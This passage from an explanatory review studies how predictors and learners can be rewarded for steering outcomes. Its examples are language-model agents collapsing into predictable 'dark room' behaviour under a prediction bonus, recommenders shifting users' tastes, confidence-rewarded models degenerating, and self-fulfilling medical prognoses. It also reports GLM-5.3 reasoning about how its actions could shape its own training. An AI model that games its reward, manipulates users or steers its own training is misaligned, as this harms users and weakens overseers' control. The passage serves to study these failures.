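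Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found an unintended incentive of this kind. Wang trained language models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated world. Completing a task earned 10 points. Because success was rare, Wang added a small bonus for prediction, a common kind of remedy. At each step the model forecast a few features of its next observation, such as where it would be and whether it would see any objects, and a program scored the forecast. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in score since the previous step. Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, so the bonuses add up to at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success.

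Models of all three sizes ended up predicting their observations perfectly and completing no tasks. They spent all fifty steps of each episode in situations they could predict.

The cause is the way GRPO, a popular training method, scores each attempt relative to a group of others. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn prediction bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. After the division, their scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training strongly reinforces the attempt that predicted best. If the bonuses were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, and the scores would be the same. Wang's software pools individual steps instead of whole attempts, but the algebra is the same.

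The process then reinforces itself, because as training favours predictable situations, the model succeeds less often, more groups consist entirely of failures, and the bonus determines more of the updates. Cutting the bonus to a tenth did not prevent the collapse. Removing only the division by the standard deviation did prevent it, and the 4-billion-parameter model then completed 51.6% of its tasks late in training, about the same as the 49.5% it completed with no prediction bonus. A random bonus of similar variability, which the model could not influence, cut success to 23.4% rather than to zero. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run each, but the collapse recurred in eleven runs and also in a simulated online shop.

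Wang also trained on the same prediction targets with ordinary supervised learning, which gives no credit for choosing actions that lead to easy observations. At 4 billion parameters, the model completed more tasks than before. Training on shuffled or random targets helped at least as much, so the gain did not come from better forecasts of the world. The gradient analysis predicts the contrast between the two methods. The contrast was weaker at 8 billion parameters, where two of three supervised runs also fell to zero success, in a way that Wang's explanation does not cover.

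### Tests for hidden incentives

All these agents were explicitly, or almost explicitly, rewarded for predictability. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a learner that is only supposed to do well on the present step will also learn to improve its future. A complicated system might fail to steer its future only because it lacks the skill, so they built two worlds so simple that steering means moving a single number past a threshold or preferring one of two actions. If a learner doesn't steer even there, its training probably didn't push it to.

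#### A wrong forecast that pays

In the supervised test, the learner forecasts two random quantities, A and B, at every step, and its penalty is the squared error. Both quantities have an average of zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But whenever the learner's forecast for B exceeds 0.5, the variance of A drops to zero at the next step.

The expected squared error of a forecast is the variance of the target plus the square of the forecast's distance from the average. If σ² is the normal variance of A, and B has a variance of 1, the losses per step come to:

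| Forecast for B, repeated every step | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 1 | σ² + 1 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The wrong forecast pays when σ² exceeds 0.25. With a variance of 1, it lowers the total from 2 to 1.25.

Gradient descent doesn't learn to accept error on B in exchange for a lower loss on A. Each update moves the forecast for B back towards zero because of the error on B, while the benefit appears a step later in the loss on A, which contains no term for the forecast of B. Plain learners almost always passed the test.

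Population-based training changed the result. It trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters. It also varies their settings, such as how fast they learn. Once a learner's forecast for B has drifted above 0.5, A becomes perfectly predictable, so the learner gets a low loss and is copied into the next generation. These populations often failed the test. Failures were more common in large populations, where an outlier is more likely, and when selection was more frequent.

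#### A prisoner's dilemma with one's past self

In the other test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent is its own previous choice:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point immediately and loses it a full point at the next step. An agent that defects forever earns −1/2 per step, and one that cooperates forever earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to care only about the present reward, so they want it to defect. Cooperation would mean the agent had begun to give up present reward to improve its own future circumstances.

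Plain learners defected, but learners under population-based training often cooperated, even though each learner's update rule still counted only the present reward. One reason is that selection happens after several steps, when a cooperator has already profited from its earlier cooperation. Agents also cooperated when the selection procedure was replaced with an outer loop that maximised reward summed over several steps, so the effect does not depend on copying successful learners.

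Population-based training also produced cooperation when selection took place after every step, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favors cooperation because an agent's current and previous actions are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step, so its payoff tends to come from the better row of the table. Suppose a whole population cooperates and one agent switches to defection. It earns 1/2 while the rest earn 0, and selection copies it. At the next step it earns −1/2 and becomes a candidate for replacement, so defection keeps appearing but has trouble taking over.

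#### Why a short-sighted Q-learner cooperated

The same correlation can mislead a single learner without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning that optimized only the current step's reward. The agent took the action with the higher average reward so far 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the agent settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time.

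The agent's previous choice usually matches its present one, so most of its experience of cooperation comes right after cooperation, where it earns 0, and most of its experience of defection comes right after defection, where it earns −1/2. If the previous choice were instead random, with equal odds of each, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the agent would defect.

Consider an agent that currently favours cooperation. Its occasional defections earn 1/2, so the average for defection creeps upwards. When it overtakes the average for cooperation, the agent starts to defect, loses half a point almost every step, and soon drives that average down again. It then goes back to cooperating. Let f be the share of the time in which the agent favours cooperation. Ignoring the moments when it switches, the two averages are:

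defection: 0.45(f − 0.95) ÷ (0.95 − 0.9f)

cooperation: −0.0475 ÷ (0.05 + 0.9f)

The two averages are equal, at about −0.05, when f is about 0.94, and the agent then cooperates in 89% of steps. Krueger and colleagues measured averages of about −0.07 in the cooperating runs. The formulas also allow an agent that always favours defection, with averages of −0.45 for defection and −0.95 for cooperation. The remaining runs ended with almost exactly these averages.

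This failure was less common in a larger set of runs, where ten of thirty agents cooperated, compared with three of five earlier. It also required the researchers to plant a first memory in which defection had earned −1/2, and to start the agent as if it had just cooperated. Without these starting conditions, every agent learned to defect. Once cooperation took hold, it lasted even in runs of 50,000 steps. So short-sighted training can, given an unlucky start, sustain behaviour that serves the future, even though nothing in the training aims at the future.

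#### Moving learners between worlds

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the world and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner makes its world calmer or leaves behind a record of cooperation, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Selection compares learners with one another, so changing the world in these ways no longer gives a learner an advantage.

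This brought the results of both tests nearly back to those of plain learners, and in thirty runs no Q-learner went on to cooperate most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached 20%. The remedy assumes that the copies are interchangeable and don't affect each other, which is easy to arrange when each learner is a table of four rewards.

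### Simulated recommenders

Krueger and colleagues next built a crude news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network predicts which article the next reader will click, and its prediction decides which article appears at the top. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and readers who see a topic at the top become more interested in it. The network learns by ordinary supervised training. In half of the trials, the researchers added population-based training with twenty networks, selecting for accuracy every ten steps.

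With selection, accuracy rose faster, but so did the changes in who visited the site and what they liked. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. More accurate networks might change readers more for reasons unrelated to the incentive, so Krueger and colleagues also compared training with and without selection at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more change than plain training above 60% accuracy, and with less change below that level. They conclude that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

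The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because accuracy in this world depends partly on how predictable the readers have become. Two networks with equal accuracy may have reached it through different combinations of learning about the readers and influencing them. The pattern also appeared only when the audience began as a fairly even mixture and its make-up changed faster than individual readers' interests.

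Context swapping failed in this experiment: without selection it mainly slowed learning, and with selection it barely changed how far readers shifted. The twenty sites start out identical but drift apart as their readers change, so a network that moves between them repeatedly has to make predictions about readers it was not trained on. A real company would have the same problem if it rotated models among groups of users who had already diverged.

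The researchers built the influence on readers into this world, including the rates at which loyalty and interest respond to the top article. They could hold the readers and the score fixed and change only the training procedure, which nobody can do as cleanly on a working site. The result supports a claim about training procedures, but the size of the shift depends on rates the researchers picked. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) gives the same warning about simulated recommenders in general, that modelling choices shape the outcome. A plain learner behaved well in a two-number test, but that result is limited too, because the learner had no model of its audience to plan with.

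#### Recommenders that plan ahead

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied recommenders rewarded for engagement, meaning how much users value what they choose. Predictability helps a recommender get more reward, though the reward doesn't include prediction error. Each simulated user has a taste, represented as a direction, and picks items at random with a bias towards those that match it. The strength of the bias depends on the taste, so some tastes make users choosy and consistent while others make them erratic.

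Suppose a user chooses between an item that fits their taste perfectly, worth 1, and its opposite, worth −1. At a bias of 1, the user picks the better item 88% of the time, for an average engagement of 0.76. At a bias of 4, the user picks it more than 99.9% of the time, average engagement rises to almost 1, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.53 bits to nearly zero. A recommender can therefore increase engagement by moving users towards tastes that make their choices more consistent. The simulated users make this easier because they drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy.

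Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over the long term. They then scored the chosen items by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the feed had been random.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
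| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest on its own measure by shifting users' tastes into one small region. The items users ended up choosing had no value by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction but less far, so removing the reward for planning ahead reduced the influence without eliminating it. The third recommender was also rewarded for items that users would have valued with their initial or random-feed tastes. It got somewhat less engagement but kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

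Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this world so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive. To rely less on hand-written users, they also used records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had picked to train a model of how tastes change. A company could do the same with its own logs before releasing a new recommender. The model learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. A recommender trained with the penalty inside this model scored 15.52 on the three measures combined when tested on the original simulated users, compared with 16.05 when trained directly on those users.

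The learned model ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated the total for the one without a penalty, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. The researchers could look up the true figure because they were working in a simulation. Logs from real users would record clicks but not tastes, so a company could check such a model only by how well it predicts clicks.

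## Evidence from language models

Wang's household agents started out as language models, which developers first train purely to predict. In this stage, called pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a large archive of text. Later stages often train the model on text it wrote itself. Its outputs can change what it has to predict next only when it is trained this way.

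### Predicting text that already exists

Suppose half the letters in an archive open with "To whom it may concern" and the other half with "Dear" followed by one of 32 equally common names. The first word has 1 bit of entropy. The rest of the greeting is certain after "To", while the name after "Dear" has 5 bits of entropy. A perfectly accurate model therefore has an average loss of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 bits per greeting.

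The model can't reduce this loss by favouring the easy opening. If it gives "To" a probability of 90%, its average loss on the first word rises by 0.74 bits, from 1 to 1.74. Its loss on the later words stays the same, because the software always gives it the archive's next word, whatever it predicted, and half the letters still continue with a name.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare pretraining to predicting the output of a camera, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into internet text and then into training data. They define a pure predictor as a model that makes each output the best prediction it can, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Pretraining on fixed text rewards this behavior. But they also warn that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict,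 it could do anything on inputs unlike its training data.

### Preparing for later words

Pretraining rewards one kind of forward planning. The model can't change the text, but it can learn to prepare for its own later calculations. As a transformer (the usual design for language models) processes each word, it stores intermediate results, called hidden states, that it can use at later words. The loss at the twentieth word depends partly on hidden states from the fifth, so the gradient from that loss also adjusts how the model processes the fifth word.

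Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways that earlier hidden states could become useful for predicting later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something that may help predict a later word, even though it doesn't help with the present one. With breadcrumbs, the computations that help most with the present word also happen to help later. Wu et al. measured pre-caching by training some models with a stop-gradient, which keeps later losses from adjusting earlier hidden states. These myopic models can leave breadcrumbs but have no incentive to pre-cache.

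The first test used sequences of random numbers, each with a switch. The correct answer was the current number, x, when the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it was on. A small network does much better if it calculates each sine when the number arrives. Ordinary models learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored sines were never needed. Their loss was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

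On ordinary English the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters:

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic version kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. In another test, a model was trained to predict only the current word, using earlier hidden states from the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later words made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the current one. But this preparation, called pre-caching, became more important with size in a series of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

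*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's calculations before each token contained about the tokens it would write later, and found that the amount also depended on the task. With text generated from a formal grammar, this information decreased steadily with distance. On a task that favours working backwards from the end, the calculations contained a comparatively large amount of information about distant tokens.

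A language model can plan its calculations well ahead without any incentive to make the text simpler. The same ability could help it steer text that it writes itself.

### When a model trains on its own text

Each token a chatbot writes becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next one, so its outputs affect its later inputs. But it is not rewarded for this influence unless someone trains it on the result.

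On-policy distillation is one way of doing that, and Fu, Huang and colleagues describe it as increasingly common in the training of reasoning models. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model grades every token:

penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

This penalty, averaged over the tokens the student might write, is the divergence between student and teacher. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described a version with a discount factor of zero, so each token receives only its own penalty. With a discount factor of one, each token would also receive the full penalties of the tokens after it.

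The letters show what this changes. Suppose the teacher has learned the archive perfectly. The student imitates it perfectly after "To", but has an average divergence of 1 bit after "Dear" because it is bad at names. The total divergence then depends on how often the student writes "To":

| Share of greetings with "To" | Divergence on first word | Average divergence on later words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
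| 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 67% | 0.082 | 0.333 | 0.415 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

With no credit for later tokens, the student does best by copying the teacher, which writes "To" as the first word 50% of the time. With full credit, the student does best by raising this to two thirds, which steers the text towards greetings it can imitate well.

This steering has a limit, because a student that always wrote "To" would have a higher total divergence from the teacher than one that steered less or not at all. The incentive to steer also shrinks as the student improves, because a student that can imitate the teacher equally well after either opening gains nothing by avoiding names. In most of the earlier examples, by contrast, a stronger predictor was more likely to find a way to steer.

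Thinking Machines Lab used a discount factor of zero because it was simpler and a higher one, though more correct mathematically, did not improve performance. With this setting, a student model went from 60% to 70% on a set of competition mathematics problems in about 150 updates. Withholding credit for later tokens apparently did little harm to performance here, but nobody measured whether a higher discount factor would have made the student's text more predictable.

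In one of their examples, a student's earlier text made its later tokens easy to predict. The question was about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the student treated it as arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalised the words that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. A discount factor above zero would have given the earlier words some credit for that predictability.

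### Rewards for confidence

In 2025 several research groups trained models without outside feedback, rewarding them for confidence in their own text. The researchers hoped that confident answers would tend to be correct, so that a model could improve at mathematics without an answer key.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared three rewards of this kind. One of them is the log loss with its sign reversed:

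reward = average of log(probability the model gave to each token it wrote)

The model now produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it gives "To" a probability of 70%, it writes "To" 70% of the time, so every forecast is a fixed point. The divergence is always zero, and the entire loss is entropy. Ignoring differences in the greetings' lengths, the model can reduce its loss from 3.5 bits to zero by always writing "To whom it may concern".

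This depends on reinforcement learning, which follows the influence term as well as the accuracy term. The accuracy term is zero at every forecast, so ordinary next-token training on the model's own greetings would not push it towards the easy greeting, just as supervised training gave no push towards the more predictable outcome for Alice and Bob.

The other two rewards were for low entropy at each token and for predictions far from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards make the model's output less varied.

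#### Early gains, then decline

Models of 1.7, 3 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. Their scores generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, in some cases below the untrained model's score. Some runs collapsed, and the answers suddenly became shorter.

Most of the early gain was in how the model presented its answers. On a 500-problem test, the 3-billion-parameter model went from 260 to 288 answers that were both correct and in the required format, while its total of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. Its answers had become shorter and more direct, so it more often got as far as stating a result in the right place. After another 20 updates, it got clearly fewer problems right.

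Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of words like "but" and "wait", which often come where the reasoning could continue in several ways. A model rewarded for low entropy learns to avoid such points, and so misses chances to notice mistakes. In the smallest model, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third over 80 updates. In the largest, it stopped falling after 20 updates, about when scores generally began to drop, so the loss of these words probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

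The decline also did not occur in every model. A model already trained extensively in mathematics kept improving throughout. Models previously tuned to follow instructions improved little, perhaps because their entropy was low to begin with.

#### The same answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each problem, and rewarded each solution whose final answer matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. At its peak, the trained model scored roughly twice as high as the original model on new problems.

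On the third set, performance peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time because the model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, since 32 identical answers always agree. Performance collapsed in a similar way when they trained for longer on one of the other sets.

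One recommended remedy is to stop training early, using a few problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable training when the reward comes from a different view of the data or is otherwise separated from the model's current behaviour. Both remedies restore a check that the model can't satisfy just by becoming more consistent.

### How close this comes to a dark room

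These models resemble the agent that minimises entropy and so stays in the dark. In the dark room argument, a fixed prior could draw the agent out. The nearest equivalent here is a penalty for moving away from the original model, which Zhang and colleagues included. In a simplified version, the model minimises:

H(q) + β × D(q, p)

Here q is the distribution of texts the model writes, p is the original model's distribution, and β is the weight of the penalty. When β is 1, the quantity is the average surprise from the two-room example. For any β up to 1, it is lowest when the model writes only the text that was most probable under the original model. That text is "To whom it may concern", which had a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/64 for each "Dear" greeting. If β is above 1, the model still writes some "Dear" greetings, but even at 2 it would write "To whom it may concern" 97% of the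 time.

Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 0.005. Their training method rescales the rewards, so we can't compare it directly with β. But the formula suggests that a weak penalty mostly affects which predictable text the model produces, and doesn't stop the model from becoming predictable.

A model rewarded for confidence differs from an agent that retreats to a dark room, because it simplifies only its own writing and the mathematics problems stay as hard as before. Wang's agents came closer to the dark-room case, because they acted in a simulated house and settled into situations where they could predict what they would see.

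In both cases, only the part that the reward measured became predictable, so the models had not acquired a general tendency toward predictability. After the model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment collapsed, it wrote nearly random tokens before its standard answer. The entropy of the text from Wang's collapsed agents also went back up.

Wang also tried rewarding agents for the confidence they reported. The agents reported high confidence almost from the start, so their rewards hardly differed between attempts and training had little to reinforce. They did not collapse. In the final test they completed 38.6% of their tasks, compared with an average of 44.1% without the reward, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the agents could earn the reward just by claiming to be confident, they did not need to seek out predictable situations.

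Wang took an agent that had collapsed into the dark room, removed the division by the standard deviation that had caused the collapse, and trained it for 50 more updates, but it never completed a task. Agents did much better if the prediction bonus faded out early, before performance began to fall, and one such run finished at 40.1%. Late repairs probably failed partly because an agent that always fails gets no reward for success to learn from.

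All these experiments explicitly rewarded predictability. They show that language models can find degenerate ways to become predictable, but they don't show that pretraining gives models an incentive to do so.

### Testing whether a model favours simple outcomes

A pretrained model could still have learned to steer what it later observes, because on fixed text a network that reports true probabilities behaves the same as one that reports whatever scores best. Hubinger and colleagues list several things a language model might be, including a predictive model of the world, an agent minimising its loss, and an agent maximising its long-run accuracy. Researchers could try to tell these apart by telling a model that people will act on its forecast, then checking whether it favours simple, predictable outcomes.

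A change in the forecast alone would not show steering, because an honest forecaster also has to allow for its readers' reactions. In a more precise test based on the bank-run example, the prompt would explain how depositors respond. An honest forecaster should then answer 10%, 60% or 90%, the only accurate forecasts, while a score maximiser should answer 100%. The researchers would then repeat the question with the numbers changed so that calm is the more predictable outcome. A score maximiser would switch to a reassuring forecast, but a model that just tends to sound alarming would not.

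Imitation makes the results harder to interpret. Hubinger and colleagues note that a pure predictor may behave like an agent if it is predicting one. A model that exaggerates the risk of a bank run might be imitating commentators in its training data who had their own reasons to exaggerate.

None of the experiments described above makes this comparison. Wu and colleagues measured preparation for text that the model could not change, and the other experiments rewarded predictability or agreement with a teacher. For models trained only on fixed text, the case against steering rests much more on what the gradient rewards than on observed behaviour.

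#### Models that reason about their own training

There is some evidence that current models can reason about how their outputs affect later training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe transcripts they reviewed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce what it was doing and so affect future models. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training.

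Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 only to predict. It also used reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning to work out what would be rewarded. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but they warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

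*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports similar reasoning during reinforcement learning. In one group of examples, the model reasons about how training might favour one forecast over another. A predictor that deliberately steered its own training would need to reason like this. But a model can reason this way without trying to change the event it is forecasting, and neither report shows a model making the world easier to predict.

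## Evidence from deployed prediction systems

Nobody acted on the language models' predictions in those experiments, but doctors, job centres and websites act on predictions every day. Their records can show whether a prediction changed what happened next, though they seldom show whether anyone trained or selected the system in a way that rewarded it for causing the change.

### Prognoses that confirm themselves

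*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, an article on predicting recovery from coma, describes a 62-year-old called Hans whose heart stops. Doctors resuscitate him, but he stays unconscious and tests suggest severe brain damage. The doctors and his family decide to withdraw life support, and Hans dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because his death looks the same as one the doctors had correctly foreseen. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment.

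When doctors withdraw treatment because of a mistaken prognosis, the resulting deaths end up in the data used to build prediction models. Suppose 100 coma patients show a certain sign, and 10 of them would recover with continued treatment. If doctors consider the sign hopeless and withdraw treatment from all 100, the records will contain 100 deaths. A model trained on those records will predict certain death for the next patient with the sign, and testing it on the same kind of records will reveal no error.

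Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many recoveries doctors might be missing. They asked 38 international experts to review 1,431 deaths at one American centre. Most of these patients had died after doctors who expected a poor neurological outcome withdrew life support. The other 564 had died of organ failure or a second cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors had held back some treatments. Three or four experts looked at each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if treatment had continued.

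| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it this high | All experts thought it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The experts agreed that more than a third of the patients had almost no chance, and their typical estimate was below 1%. So most of these prognoses were probably right, but a minority of patients may have died because of them. These figures are opinions about what would have happened, and the experts who gave them knew that the patients had died. Experts at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders.

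In the German study *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had recovered well. In the first week, some of these 33 had shown warning signs that, taken alone, wrongly suggested a poor outcome. Pupil and corneal reflexes were absent in 5 of the 29 whom doctors had tested, and 2 of 19 had brain activity of the worst type. By the fourteenth day, 16 patients in the study had two or more warning signs, and none of them recovered well.

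This is good evidence that the combined signs predict a poor outcome even when doctors don't act on them. The sample is small, and even if the true recovery rate were 17%, a group of 16 patients would have no recoveries about one time in twenty. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger Korean and Italian studies, from settings with little or no withdrawal of care, that found no false alarms for any recommended pair of signs. The 39 patients they excluded because of early withdrawal also had test results at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care.

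The two studies are compatible because the reliability of a prognosis depends on when it is made. At the American centre, half of the withdrawals of treatment for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest. In the German study, single signs were still misleading at that stage, and waiting and retesting removed most of the errors. Neither study suggests that anyone withdrew treatment to make a prognosis come true.

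### Models that stay accurate while patients do worse

A prediction model can confirm itself in a similar way when doctors use it to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

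To put invented numbers on this, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing ones:

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 100 | 120 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

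The AUC is a standard measure of a medical model's discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who survive from those who die. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises because the patients with the worse forecast now do even worse. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 20 more patients had died.

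Log loss would mislead the hospital too. If the model keeps forecasting 60% and 40% survival, its average loss falls from 0.97 to 0.91 bits after deployment. Retraining it on the new data lowers the loss to 0.85 bits, because it then correctly forecasts 20% survival for the patients who were denied treatment because of its forecasts. The original training could not reward the model for these effects, because the records were older than the model. But if the hospital tried several models and kept the one with the lowest loss after deployment, that selection would be an outer loop that could favour a harmful model over a harmless one.

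Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a change in AUC has no fixed meaning. They assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The meaning then depends on the old policy and the new one:

| Old policy | New policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
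| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers many useful models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge and give them extra follow-up care. If the care works, fewer of the high-risk patients come back and the model looks less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might abandon it even though it was helping to prevent readmissions.

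Calibration, which compares forecast probabilities with actual frequencies, is better at detecting change. In the radiotherapy example, the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But calibration cannot distinguish harm from benefit, because a model that improved survival to 60% would be wrong by the same amount. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not affected anyone's outcome. Its forecast for each group matches the survival rate at both times, so the rate hasn't changed. The hospital either treated each group as before or made changes that didn't affect survival.

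These results come from theory and simulated data. In the simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, and this did not require unusually strong treatments or large differences in how patients responded. To find out whether a real model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to randomly selected doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They note that regulators in the United States and Europe still focus on monitoring predictive performance.

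### Recommenders and search engines

Among deployed systems, recommenders are the ones people most often suspect of having learned to change their users. Stuart Russell claims that a recommender optimised for clicks will make its users more predictable, and that this happens because the optimisation favours recommenders that have this effect. Simulations have shown both the effect and this cause, but in environments designed to allow them. Field data have mostly been used to test a simpler claim, that the arrangement of items on a page changes what people click.

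In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to test this for online search. While people searched as usual, the extension randomly rearranged their results in the background, imitating the effect of an update to the search algorithm. Because the arrangement was random, the quality of the results could not explain a difference in clicks between arrangements. The researchers analysed tens of thousands of clicks, and they did not need to change the search engine because the extension altered pages in the user's own browser.

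*Performative power* is a firm's ability to change what people do by changing its algorithm. It is defined as the largest average change in behaviour that the firm could cause with any of the actions open to it. Nobody can try every action, but the effect of any single action sets a minimum. Suppose a result gets 40 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 25 in second. A search engine that can swap the top two results can then move at least 15 clicks per 100 searches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that the effect of position is a valid minimum if a small change to the engine's scores is enough to swap neighbouring results, and if what one person sees does not affect what another person clicks.

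Because position affects clicks, a click predictor can also make its own forecasts come true without changing anyone's tastes. For example, an app might show two equally appealing stories, with readers clicking whichever is on top 30% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the predictor forecasts 30% for story A and 20% for story B, the app puts A on top and both forecasts come true. If the forecasts were swapped, the app would put B on top and they would still come true. The predictor would look well calibrated in the app's logs either way, although it had detected no real difference between the stories.

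This kind of influence does not establish Russell's claim. The search experiment measures how page layout affects clicks at the time, but Russell's claim is about users who remain more predictable afterwards. A search engine could also have great power over clicks even if it received no credit in training for using that power.

To test Russell's claim directly, a company could randomly assign users to two recommenders that differed only in whether training or model selection rewarded them for later clicks. After some months, it would show both groups the same randomly chosen items, fit a new predictor to each group using equal amounts of data, and compare the errors. Both groups need to see the same items because a recommender can make clicks easier to predict just by narrowing what it shows. If the rewarded recommender's users were easier to predict, that would support both halves of the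 claim. None of the field studies described here makes this comparison, so the claim remains a plausible hypothesis about real platforms.

### Testing for influence

Detecting influence is easier. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that a company or hospital can run before it trains a model. The organization assigns each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" by coin toss, lets people act on the prediction, and compares how often the event happens in the two groups. A standard statistical test then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would readily produce.

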